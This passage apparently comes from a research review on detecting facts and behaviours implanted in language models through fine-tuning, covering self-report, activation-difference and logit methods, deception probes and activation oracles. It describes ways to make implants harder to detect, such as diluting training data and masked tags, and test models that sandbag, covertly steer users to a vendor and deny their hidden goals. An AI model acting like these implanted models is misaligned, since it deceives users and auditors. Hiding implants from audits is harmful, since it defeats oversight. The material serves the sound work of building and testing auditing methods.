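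The verbalisation rate also falls when the behaviours are unfamiliar. On Qwen3 14B, training on seven categories gave a rate of 64.4% for new behaviours from those categories, but the rate on AuditBench models levelled off at about 10%. The increase from 0.6B to 14B was measured on familiar kinds of behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how size affects the reporting of unfamiliar ones.

### Preferences that models learn but cannot report

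Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, come closer to comparing model sizes at matched uptake. They trained Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character's choices depend on randomly assigned weights for five attributes, such as noise and price. The training data included the choices but not the weights.

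The researchers then inferred the weights behind each model's choices and separately asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute. They measured learning by the correlation between the implied and intended weights, and self-report accuracy by the correlation between the implied and reported weights. Models of every size eventually scored about 0.9 on learning. Only the 32B model began to recover accurate self-report during training. The 4B and 8B models ended up with negative correlations on self-report, so their reports tended to be the reverse of their behaviour.

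Self-report also came later than the behaviour. In a separate 32B run, learning was at 0.82 and self-report at about 0.25 at an early checkpoint. By a later checkpoint, learning had risen to 0.92 and self-report to 0.83. A model can therefore pass a test of whether it has learned an implant well before it can describe the implant, and longer training may make the implant easier to report without changing the behaviour much.

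The 0.83 score isn't directly comparable with the smaller models' scores, because Atkinson and colleagues chose that run's settings partly for accurate self-report and didn't tune the smaller models the same way. A repeat of the experiment with Gemma 4 partly addresses this problem. Across 15 sampled configurations, some runs of the 31B model combined strong learning with accurate self-report, but none of the smaller model's runs did.

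However, the 14B Qwen reported its preferences much more accurately when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. In a standard size series, the 14B model's failure would have looked like an effect of its size, though a change in training could largely correct it. Hahami and colleagues (2026) trained small models to introspect and similarly concluded, in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, that this ability is "not fixed by scale alone".

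### Self-reports without an adapter

There is some evidence that commercial models can describe trained behaviour without special help. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on wrong answers to trivia questions, which can make a model's behaviour harmful more broadly. The models then rated themselves as more harmful than they had before fine-tuning, and more harmful than they did after later training corrected them. An auditor could tell from such a rating that something had changed, but not which behaviour had been trained. The experiment also doesn't compare models of different sizes.

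Studies of ordinary traits give little reason to expect models' self-reports to improve steadily with size. *Don't Ask* (2026) compares models' numerical ratings of their emotional states with probe readings of their activations. Between 1B and 27B parameters, larger models' ratings didn't better reflect the specific state being rated. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), human raters judged the behaviour of nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their judgements were unrelated or opposed to the models' self-descriptions on every trait except wordiness. Neither study involves implants, and a model may find it easier to report a behaviour recently added by fine-tuning than a general trait.

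### Who benefits from better self-report

The Qwen3 series gives no sign that larger models, up to 14B, more readily describe their implanted behaviours to an auditor who can only chat with them. The 32B preference results suggest that this might change in larger models, but the researchers helped the model a great deal by telling it which character to consider, listing the five attributes and asking for a weight on each. An auditor who didn't already know about the implanted preferences would have no reason to ask those questions. Results for unaided 70B models don't settle the matter either, because researchers had trained many of those models not to confess.

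An introspection adapter helps an auditor more on larger models, at least for familiar kinds of behaviour. But building the adapter requires the original model's weights and a large collection of copies of it with implanted behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues found that 40% of their training behaviours were enough to match the full set's performance on AuditBench, but even that requires training hundreds of models. A frontier developer could meet these requirements, but an outside auditor usually could not.

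*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) also suggests that models contain information that ordinary questions don't bring out. The study trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate "observer" role, then tested it on problems such as flattery and cheating on coding tasks. Each method was scored on how often it rated a randomly chosen bad case above a good one, where guessing would give 0.5. The observer averaged 0.907, compared with 0.776 for asking the assistant directly. Two larger models trained on the same data, but without access to the 27B model's internal computation, scored 0.684 and 0.647. An auditor may therefore do better with a tool built into the target model than with a more capable model outside it.

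Training a model to report on its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models became better at predicting their own behaviour after fine-tuning, but their behaviour shifted in the process. An auditor using an introspection adapter can at least remove it and check whether the model behaves as reported.

The comparison across model sizes measures only correct reports. If larger models with the adapter also invented more behaviours, or described invented ones more convincingly, the rise from 37.7% to 77.3% would help an auditor less than it appears to. None of these experiments counts unprompted mentions across several sizes of one model family. A larger model might describe its implant more accurately when questioned but bring it up less often in conversation.

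## How the amount and mixture of insertion data changes the traces

A researcher who wants a less conspicuous implant can train on fewer documents about it, or keep all the documents and add unrelated text. Cutting 40,000 documents about baking cakes at 450°F to 10,000 reduces the amount of insertion data. Adding 40,000 ordinary web pages to the original 40,000 documents changes only the mixture, because the model is still trained on all the original documents. Replacing half of the documents with web pages changes both, so the researcher couldn't tell which change had affected the traces.

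### Training on fewer documents

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that when a model is trained on fewer documents, the traces in its activations are weaker, but it also learns the implanted fact less well. A weaker trace may therefore only mean that the model did not fully learn the fact.

How far a researcher can reduce the insertion data probably depends on the fact. A false account of the Kansas vote should be easier to hide than a false law of gravity, because it takes less data to implant.

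### Adding ordinary web pages

Minder and colleagues kept the insertion data at 40,000 documents per fact and added up to 80,000 pages from C4, a large public collection of web text. They used Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and averaged the results over three facts: the baking advice, the Kansas vote and the approval of Relyvrio.

To look for traces, they again averaged the activation differences on unrelated texts, a method they call the Activation Difference Lens. They translated this average into words, and a language model judged how many of the top 20 words fitted the subject of the insertion data. They also steered the implanted model by adding the average to its activations while it answered ordinary requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They then measured how closely the steered answers resembled the insertion documents. For uptake, they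 took the mean of the open-ended, multiple-choice and context comparison scores.

| Insertion data to web text | Web pages added | What happened to the traces |
|---|---|---|
| 1:0.1 | 4,000 | Much weaker in general, and already gone in Llama |
| 1:1 | 40,000 | The automated investigator averaged no more than 2 out of 5 |
| 1:2 | 80,000 | Steered answers were close to ordinary ones in all three models, but some relevant words remained in Qwen |

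At a ratio of 1:0.1, only one text in eleven is unrelated to the implant, yet this small addition has a large effect. Less training can't explain the effect, because the model still reads all 40,000 insertion documents and trains for longer overall.

The investigator's average score of just under 2 at 1:1 means it usually worked out that the training was about baking. In the marking scheme for implanted facts, 1 means no valid information, 2 means identifying the core topic, and higher scores require specific facts. The investigator can't say what the model now gets wrong, but a human auditor who knew to ask about baking would probably find the 450°F oven within a few questions.

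Llama lost its traces fastest, but its uptake also fell, so part of the reduction probably comes from a weaker implant. In Qwen and Gemma, the traces shrank as the share of web text grew, with a considerably smaller loss of uptake, so these two models are better evidence that a model can keep an implanted fact while its traces fade. Even for them, the mean of three tests may obscure a decline on one test, since a model can keep scoring near the ceiling on open-ended questions while doing worse on the context comparison.

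The poisoning experiments showed that a model can learn an implant even when the insertion data is much more diluted. But learning to produce gibberish is much simpler than learning a detailed false account of baking, and those experiments didn't measure traces.

### Why a few unrelated pages make such a difference

Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cake, the model can improve its predictions by favouring cake whatever text it is given, and this never makes its predictions worse during training. If some of the documents are about plumbing or tennis, the same bias makes the model worse at predicting them, so training reduces it.

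They tested this idea by running the original and implanted models side by side and removing the lean from the implanted one. Let δ be the average activation difference, and let P be the operation that picks out the part of an activation lying along δ. They replaced each of the implanted model's activations with

h̃ = P h_original + (I − P) h_implanted,

where I leaves an activation unchanged. The new activation matches the original model along δ and the implanted model in every other direction.

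Removing the lean made all three models worse at predicting the insertion documents, which suggests that the lean had been helping with those predictions. Qwen and Llama became better at predicting ordinary web text, so the lean had been hurting their predictions there. Gemma didn't improve on web text, but its activations had moved so far from the original model's that replacing them along other directions was also disruptive. In models trained with web text mixed in, the lean was smaller, and removing it did less damage to predictions of the insertion documents.

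On this account, narrow training data is the main cause of the traces, and other results from the same researchers support this. Ordinary chat training, which covers a wide range of subjects, left few or no detectable traces, and training on a moderately narrow domain left weaker traces than the implants did. The researchers also tried to suppress the unwanted concept directly during fine-tuning, with only a limited effect on the traces. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible while preserving the implant.

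### A tag that the model reads but doesn't learn to write

In addition to mixing, Slocum and colleagues put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document. They mask the tag during training, which means that errors in predicting it don't count. The model therefore reads the tag but isn't trained to produce it.

The tag marks the text where a lean towards baking helps prediction. Tagged documents are always about baking, while untagged web pages can be about anything, so a model that leans towards baking only after the tag predicts both well. Users don't type the tag, so the lean should seldom show up in conversation. The fact still has to carry over to untagged text, and it evidently does, because the implanted models give the false baking advice in ordinary conversations.

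Using the tag and the web text together made unprompted mentions of the implant less frequent. Uptake in Llama 3.3 70B was strong even though half of its training documents were web pages. This is evidence about how dilution affects uptake and what a large model says, but it doesn't show how much the same mixture weakens the activation traces at 70B. Because the tag and the web text were used together, the results also don't show how much of the drop in unprompted mentions is due to the tag.

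The tag may also introduce a weakness. If the model has learned that baking follows the tag, an auditor who typed it could probably get pages of baking advice. An outsider is unlikely to guess the tag, but anyone who knows the training recipe could try it. That gives them a way to find the implant that they would not have with a fault from ordinary training.

### Counting the words that fine-tuning boosts

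Dilution hides less from a newer method. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' logits, the scores they give to every possible next token. For a token v at a given point x in some ordinary text, the change is

Δ(v, x) = logit of v in the implanted model − logit of v in the original model.

At each point, they note the K tokens whose logits rose most. They then count how often each token is noted across many texts and show the auditor the K most frequent. They usually use the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 points, and set K = 100.

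Here is an invented example with three points, four words and K = 2. The numbers are changes in logits, except in the last column, which shows the number of points at which each word is in the top two.

| Word | Football report | Tax guide | Weather forecast | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cake | +1.4 | +1.2 | +1.3 | 3 |
| professional | +1.0 | +1.9 | +0.9 | 1 |
| penalty | +4.2 | +0.5 | −0.3 | 1 |
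| rain | −0.2 | −0.1 | +2.2 | 1 |

"Cake" ranks first because it is the only word in the top two every time, though it never has the largest rise. Averaging the changes would have put "penalty" first because of one large rise in the football report. Kocher and colleagues tried averages and mostly got noisy results or nothing.

The model might never write "cake" in any of these texts. Suppose the logit for "cake" in the football report rises from −6 to −4.6, while the logit for "whistle" is 12. "Cake" is still extremely unlikely to appear, so an auditor who reads only the model's answers would miss the change, but the rise still counts. In a real cake-baking model built on Qwen3 1.7B, the logit for "cake" rose at 29,862 of the 30,000 points, by an average of 2.94.

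The researchers compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on cake-baking data, with mixtures ranging from no web text to a 1:2 ratio of cake-baking data to web text. At every ratio, Diff Mining produced a larger share of relevant words, and an automated investigator given those words described the training better. On a version trained at 1:0.5, Diff Mining worked well with a few hundred texts and about ten tokens from each, so an auditor doesn't need much text or computing power.

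Three of the four researchers had also worked on the Activation Difference Lens, so they are unlikely to have misused it through inexperience. But they compared Diff Mining with a version that translates activation differences by passing them directly through the model's last step. Minder and colleagues had found a better translation method, which inserts the difference into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word. Diff Mining's lead over the best version may therefore be smaller. The comparison also covers only one fact and one model size.

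Even so, it changes how to read the earlier mixing results, because traces that are nearly gone according to one method may still be readable with another. Minder and colleagues had also warned that mixing might leave other problems behind. Builders of test models need to try several methods before claiming that an implant is well hidden.

### Traces of the documents themselves

Some of the boosted words reflect the style of the synthetic documents more than the implant. For a cake-baking model, the top words included "Technique", at 20.1% of points, "professionalism" at 17.4% and "Precision" at 12.2%. "Frozen", which relates to the false advice about butter, appeared at 9.6%. The documents include brochures for advanced baking seminars, written by a language model that tends to use words like "revolutionary", and the fine-tuned model has picked up this style.

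A second technique groups boosted tokens that tend to rise in the same places. In a model trained on both the baking advice and the "ignore below" comments, one group was about baking and another about code. Another group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which Kocher and colleagues trace to the headings of the synthetic documents. A fault that developed during ordinary training wouldn't come with such headings. Researchers could probably reduce this kind of trace by varying the style of their documents, without changing the amount or mixing ratio.

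The added web text can also leave a trace. As its share grew, words about the false facts became less prominent, but in many cases pornographic words became more prominent. Kocher and colleagues suggest this happened either because web pages contain a lot of such language or because earlier training had suppressed these words and the web text brought them back. An auditor could notice that someone had recently trained the model on raw web pages, even if the subject of the implant was hard to identify.

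Diff Mining also works on at least one large model. Kocher and colleagues tried it on a Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had taught 52 false claims about what AI scoring systems prefer and then trained to hide them. Its list of words included ones related to at least a third of the claims. "Chocolate", for example, matches the claim that these systems favour recipes with chocolate. Running Spanish or multilingual text through the models produced colour words, which match a claim about answers in Spanish. But Kocher and colleagues already knew all 52 claims when they matched words to them. An auditor who didn't might ignore "Tech" or "math", and even "chocolate" reveals only the subject of a claim. The researchers also didn't compare versions of the model trained with different amounts of unrelated text, so the experiment doesn't show how dilution affects the method.

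The method also needs more access than a chat window provides. The auditor must have the original model and detailed token scores from both the original and the altered model, and both models must divide text into tokens the same way. Some commercial services return scores for only the few most likely tokens, which would usually leave out a word like "cake" in a football report.

### How larger models might hide implants better

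These results suggest that model size could matter indirectly. If a larger model needs fewer documents to learn a fact as well as a smaller one does, and fewer documents leave fainter traces, then the fact should leave fainter traces in the larger model. The evidence for each step is uneven.

| Step | Evidence | Model sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models learn facts better from the same recipe | Measured | 1B to 72B |
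| Larger models need fewer documents for equal uptake | Not measured for facts, and data poisoning suggests little difference | 600M to 13B for poisoning |
| Fewer documents leave fainter traces | Measured, but uptake fell too | Within the study's range of 1B to 32B |
| Traces are fainter in larger models at matched uptake | Not measured | None |

The experiments on amount can't show whether traces depend on the number of documents or on how strongly the model holds the fact (its uptake), because uptake fell as the number of documents did. If traces simply follow uptake, two models with equal uptake will have equal traces, however many documents each one needed. In Qwen and Gemma, mixing in web text reduced the traces much more than uptake, which suggests that traces don't simply follow uptake. But cutting documents may not have the same effect as adding web text.

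A larger model may also learn both the inserted fact and the habit of leaning towards its topic faster. Suppose a 1.7B model needs 40,000 documents about baking to learn a fact, and a 70B model needs only 10,000. If the 70B model also picks up the habit of leaning towards cake four times as fast, its traces will be just as easy to notice. They would be fainter only if size helped the model learn the fact more than it helped it learn the habit.

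That may be the case, because the habit is a much simpler pattern. A model can lean towards cake without learning anything about butter or oven temperatures. In the poisoning experiments, larger models needed about as many documents as smaller ones to learn another simple pattern, producing gibberish after a trigger. If the habit behaves similarly and detailed facts become easier to learn with size, larger models could learn a fact long before the habit became strong. This is speculative, because none of these studies compared the two patterns.

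At present, people who build test models rarely use fewer documents for larger models, even if fewer would be enough. Slocum and colleagues' standard recipe uses 40,000 synthetic documents, and Sheshadri and colleagues used the same number for their document-trained 70B models. When the number stays the same, the possibility that larger models need less data is no reason to expect fainter traces in them. Their traces might even be stronger if they learn both the fact and the lean more thoroughly from the same documents.

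## Reading one model's activations without the original

An auditor who has no clean original can't subtract one model's activations from another's. They can still record the suspect model's activations and look for information in them, usually with a linear probe. For each token, the probe multiplies each of a layer's activations, h, by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant to get a single score:

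s = w · h + b

To build a truth probe, a researcher runs true and false statements through the model and, without changing the model, adjusts w and b until the true statements score above zero and the false ones below. If the probe then sorts statements on new subjects correctly, the activations contain information that separates what the model treats as true from what it treats as false. A good truth probe should therefore misclassify the statements that the model gets wrong.

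Researchers also train probes on lies and honest answers, to detect when a model's output contradicts what it internally represents as true. The two kinds of probe suit different implants. If a model has fully absorbed the claim about the 450°F oven, it isn't lying when it recommends that temperature, so even a perfect lie detector would find nothing. A model trained to flatter users and then deny doing so may internally represent its denial as false, which a lie detector could pick up. With either kind of probe, the auditor has to choose which claims or questions to test, so probes are better for confirming a suspicion than for finding something to suspect.

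### Implanted falsehoods that look true

Slocum and colleagues trained truth probes on the layer-35 activations of their implanted 70B Llamas, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They checked that the probes also worked on other collections of simple statements. They then turned multiple-choice questions about each implanted fact into pairs of statements, one false and one true. A pair counted towards the implant only if the probe misclassified both statements, for example by classifying 450°F as true and 350°F as false.

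In most pairs, the probes classified the false claim as true and the correct claim as false, except for the most egregious facts. Training had therefore changed how the model represented both claims. An auditor who ran such a probe on a list of baking claims would learn roughly what they could by asking the model, and would spot the implanted temperature only if they already knew the right one.

Passing this test is weak evidence that a model holds a fact firmly. False claims that were only stated in the model's instructions also passed, even though models often abandoned them when challenged. The probe may be detecting what the model accepts for the length of a conversation.

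### A stricter probe on a smaller model

An ordinary truth probe is trained without implanted facts, so it can't learn how they differ from real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues therefore included implanted facts when training their "adversarial probes". They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 ordinary facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 subjects, then tested it on the remaining one.

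Because some of the implants are true, a probe can't do well just by detecting whatever came from synthetic documents. It has to distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths of every kind, including implanted truths.

The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all the false events dated after the end of the model's training data and three of the five false versions of earlier events. When the researchers made the task easier by removing the true implants, the probes caught more of the false versions of earlier events, but not all of them, and still missed every later event. The most plausible implants are therefore very hard to tell from real knowledge with a linear probe, even one trained on other implants.

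The probe may flag a fact for reasons other than the model disbelieving it. The researchers examined one probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can interpret. Some features responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a statement sounded. They suspect the probe relied on the tone of surprise in the synthetic documents.

An auditor could try to reproduce this method by implanting known facts in a copy of the suspect model, much as introspection adapters require many copies with known behaviours. But the facts in the experiment all came from one recipe, so a probe trained on them might not detect something that a developer's training had introduced months earlier.

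The researchers ran the stricter test only on the 8B model, to save computing power. They justify this on the grounds that implanted beliefs are at least as strong in larger models, but that evidence comes from the models' answers and doesn't show how larger models represent the facts. Stronger beliefs could make the facts harder to distinguish from real knowledge. But a given falsehood is probably less plausible to a larger model, and the probes detected less plausible facts more easily. Comparing the two tests can't show whether the facts are harder to detect in larger models, because the 8B model had 40 implanted facts at once and each 70B model had one.

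### Probes that fail when the model talks like a pirate

Most of the evidence on model size comes from models instructed to lie, rather than models with implanted facts or behaviours. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested four sizes of Gemma 3. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to give false answers. Kumar then used linear probes to try to distinguish the two sets of answers from the activations at the last token.

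The usual score for this is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probes scored at least 0.998 at every model size. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as pirate, poetic, robotic or sarcastic, and ran the same probes again.

| Model size | Original style | Average over eight new styles |
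|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 |
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 |

From 4B upwards, the probe performed worse as model size increased, and at 27B it did no better than guessing. Kumar argues that this happened because the training data was narrow, not because lies become harder to detect in larger models. All the training examples were in a neutral style, so the probes could rely on small differences in wording between honest and dishonest answers. An instruction to talk like a pirate removes those differences, and larger models follow such instructions more faithfully.

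To test this explanation, Kumar retrained the probes at 4B and 27B on examples in four of the styles and tested them on the other four. The average score was 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. Sarcasm remained the hardest style, at about 0.93 for both sizes. If style and deception were mixed together in large models' activations, varied training shouldn't have restored the 27B probe's performance so completely.

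The choice of layer also had a large effect. For the second experiment, Kumar moved from layer 27 to layer 34 in the 27B model. At that layer, a probe trained only on neutral answers already scored 0.921 on the four unseen styles. The 4B probe trained the same way scored 0.916 in the same experiment, also far better than before. So most of the recovery at 27B came before any varied training. The neutral data gave little reason to prefer one layer to another, since the 95% interval for the best layer at 27B ran from 9 to 61 out of 62. These results support Kumar's conclusion that size isn't the cause, but they attribute less of the recovery to varied training.

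A more serious problem is that these probes detected the instruction to deceive, or perhaps an intention to deceive, and not whether the model actually lied. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model ignored the instruction and answered correctly, yet the probes classified these examples as deceptive just as reliably as the real lies. A model that denies an implanted behaviour has received no such instruction, so a near-perfect score here is little reason to expect the probes to work on implants.

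The probes also transferred badly between kinds of deception. Kumar trained each probe on one kind (false factual answers, deceptive role-play, or answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs) and tested it on the other two. In the main comparison, the average score over all pairings was between 0.42 and 0.58 at every model size.

### Lies that researchers trained into a model

Testing a lie detector on implants requires a model that knows it is lying. If researchers train a model to say that the sky is green, it may come to believe this, or it may learn to repeat the sentence without any belief about it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven existing families of implanted models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A detector may therefore fail on such a model because the model isn't lying.

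They therefore built 13 implanted models from two versions of Qwen with 27 billion parameters. Some secretly assume that the user is a woman, or a man. Others invent citations in answers about AI safety, or deliberately do badly at maths in English. All of them reason in writing before answering, and mention the hidden behaviour there before denying it to the user. The researchers kept only denials where the reasoning showed the belief.

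The researchers had trained the models on written reasoning, so that reasoning might not reflect what the models really compute. They therefore also checked whether the beliefs affected tasks unlike the training examples. In one task, the model had to translate into French a sentence about going to the bakery, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. Across such tasks, the older Qwen acted on the trained assumption in 60% of cases and the newer one in 78%.

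Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. The first is a language model that reads the suspect model's reasoning and answer. The second is a linear-style probe, based on earlier work at Apollo Research, that reads the model's activations during the answer. The third is their own Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the activations as the model replies to a follow-up question about whether it just lied. The fourth looks for a pattern in the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions put to it after the answer.

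In a comparison of 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors of instructed lying worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The ranking used a general index of capability rather than parameter count, and the models come from different families, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Still, it gives no sign that instructed lies become harder to detect as models improve.

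Results were much worse on the implanted models. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Instructed lying, same original models | Implanted models | AUROC on implanted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

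The detector that reads the model's reasoning scored 0.82 on the implanted models. But the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning, which favours this detector.

Some of the drop comes from the cut-off score that balanced accuracy requires, which the researchers set so that only 1% of ordinary conversations would be flagged. The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 shows that it still ranked many lies above honest answers, even though the cut-off was in the wrong place to separate them.

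Implanting also doesn't explain every drop. When instructions rather than training made a model hide the user's gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so these detectors seem unsuited to this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, so the training itself probably made the lie harder for that probe to detect.

### Better probes on the same implants

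Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried to improve the probes with far more varied training data. They collected 163,016 conversations, half containing a falsehood that someone could identify from the conversation or from common knowledge. For example, an assistant might misreport the result of a tool it had just used. They also designed an "axial" probe, a small neural network that reads every token of the last exchange at six layers, whereas a simple linear probe reads one token at one layer.

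They tested it on eight implanted models with 27 billion parameters, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. They asked each model whether it had a particular hidden goal, which was sometimes its own and sometimes that of another of the models. Its denial was a lie in the first case and honest in the second. They then removed the model's written reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and trained a separate probe on each model's activations.

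The median AUROC was 0.91. Five of the eight models scored between 0.90 and 0.997, the two with assumptions about gender scored 0.81 and 0.83, and the one that underperforms at maths scored 0.63. In a separate comparison on the seven shared implants, with the written reasoning left in, the median was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Simple linear probes trained on the new data scored 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer, so the larger probe accounts for at least part of the gain. The two studies also used different control questions, and nobody has separated the effects of all these changes.

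The activations may add less than these scores suggest. The researchers tried a much simpler measure, which compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" when the model is asked whether it responded truthfully. Its median AUROC was also 0.91. An auditor with access to token probabilities could compute this without looking inside the model.

A probe with a high AUROC can also have a modest detection rate. With a cut-off that flags 2% of honest denials, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies. Suppose an auditor lists 100 possible hidden goals, one of them real, and asks the model about each once. At these rates, they should expect about two false alarms and have a 40% chance of flagging the real goal. They could repeat the questions in different words, but they would still have to think of the right goal.

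The eighth model shows that the circumstances of the test matter too. Its instructions specify whether the user is a free or an enterprise customer. For enterprise customers, it steers questions about computer chips towards Bird Labs, an invented cloud provider, and denies doing so. For free customers, it behaves like the original. With a cut-off that flags 2% of honest answers in each case, the probe caught 94% of the denials made to enterprise customers but only 2% of those made to free customers, so an auditor who tested the model only as a free customer would find nothing. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is talking to a free customer.

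Something similar may explain the poor result on the maths model. When the researchers had it answer a maths question before asking about its goal, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. Putting an example of the hidden behaviour earlier in the conversation raised the score for all eight models. An auditor can do this deliberately only if they already suspect what the hidden behaviour is.

### Whether results on instructed lies carry over

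These two studies can't show how size affects the detection of implanted lies, because all their implanted models have 27 billion parameters. Cooney and colleagues call it an open question whether their upward trend extends to trained lying. Their results show that a detector's score on instructed lies poorly predicts its score on implants in the same original model. The effect of size could differ just as much between instructed lies and implants.

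Hollinsworth and colleagues provide some evidence from lies that researchers neither asked for nor implanted. Models developed in China often give false answers to politically sensitive questions because of how their developers trained them. The team put 90 such questions to five Qwen3.5 models, from 2 to 397 billion parameters, and to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. They tested whether probes could separate a model's most deceptive answers from its fully truthful ones.

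The probes scored between 0.61 and 0.80 on the 2B model and at least 0.98 on every larger one. This test is closer to an audit than tests of instructed lying are, because the model learned the falsehoods in training and wasn't told to lie during the test. But scores are already near the maximum at 9B, so they can't show a gradual change from mid-size models to the largest. The researchers also discarded 81% to 92% of each model's answers as neither clearly deceptive nor fully truthful. The truthful answers they kept came from 2 to 22 questions per model, so a probe could have scored well partly by detecting which question was asked.

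They found a similar pattern when they instructed models to carry out a hidden task while working on something else. The probes did much worse on the smallest model of each family than on the larger ones. This may be because very small models have no clear representation of their own dishonesty for a probe to detect. If so, test models of 1 or 2 billion parameters would be a poor substitute for larger ones, but we could infer little from this about the difference between 27B models and frontier models.

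The probes trained on ordinary falsehoods worked on most of the implants, so some of what they learn carries over to lies instilled by training. Such probes would plausibly work on larger implanted models too. None of this applies to implanted facts that a model sincerely holds, because there is no lie to detect. The only relevant evidence for those comes from the truth probes at 8B and 70B.

### Activation Oracles

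A probe can detect only the property it was trained on. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer any question about them in ordinary words. An auditor could ask about a model's secret without first collecting labelled examples of secrets.

The oracle starts as a copy of the original model. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and the researchers add one recorded activation, v, to the oracle's own activation, h, at each placeholder:

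h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The recorded activation is scaled to the same length as the oracle's own, so that activations from different layers have a comparable effect. The oracle is then fine-tuned on about a million examples, which train it to describe the model's instructions, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or predict the words around the recorded tokens. None of these examples comes from a model with implanted facts or behaviours.

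The researchers built oracles for Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. One test used 20 implanted Gemma models, each of which hints at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On 70B Llamas that secretly follow encoded instructions, the oracle identified the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. Because the tasks differ, these results don't show whether oracles work better on larger models. Transluce, a research organisation, published a report in August 2026 on scaling the method to models with a trillion parameters.

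Hollinsworth and colleagues tested one of Transluce's oracles on their eight implanted models. It ranked lies above honest denials well, with AUROCs from 0.80 to 1.00, and did better than the axial probe on the gender and maths models. But on five of the eight models, it usually rated a lie as more likely truthful than not. An auditor who relied on its answers for those models would have been misled, and would have needed known honest denials to find a better cut-off. With a cut-off that flags 2% of honest denials, the oracle caught 99% of the Bird Labs lies but only 6% of those from the maths model. It also takes far more compute to run than a probe.

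An auditor using an oracle may also need the original model. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle from the original model and used it on the implanted versions. An auditor with only the suspect model would have to train the oracle from that model, so the oracle would start with the same implant. Introspection adapters worked much less well on behaviours that were already in the model they were built on, and oracles might have the same weakness.

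## Where in the weights the implant sits

An auditor who has the original model can subtract its parameters from the implanted model's to get an exact record of what training changed. For a 70B model, this record has 70 billion entries, too many to read. Auditors therefore hope the implant is localised, meaning that it occupies a small part of the model that they can examine separately.

People use "localised" to mean three different things, none of which implies the others. The change to the weights can have low rank, meaning it alters each matrix in only a few directions. It can be confined to certain layers. Or an auditor may be able to read the implant, remove it or bring it out by examining or changing only a small part of the model. A low-rank change can affect every layer, and a change to a single layer can have high rank. A tiny adjustment may also bring out a behaviour even if the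 training that implanted it altered the whole model.

### What rank measures

Suppose that fine-tuning adds these numbers to a matrix with three rows and three columns:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Output 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Every row is a multiple of (2, 0, 1), so the change has rank 1. It depends on the input only through one number, twice the first activation plus the third, and adds 1, 2 and 3 times that number to the three outputs. If the 3 in the corner were a 4, the rank would be 2, although the change would be almost the same.

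Because rank is so sensitive to small differences, researchers usually break up the change, ΔW, with a singular value decomposition (SVD):

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a rank-1 matrix. It responds to the input pattern v and pushes the output in the direction u, with strength σ. The terms run from strongest to weakest. A measure called the stable rank shows how far the strongest one dominates:

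stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A change with strengths 10, 3 and 1 has an ordinary rank of 3 but a stable rank of only 1.1.

### Implanting a fact with one direction per matrix

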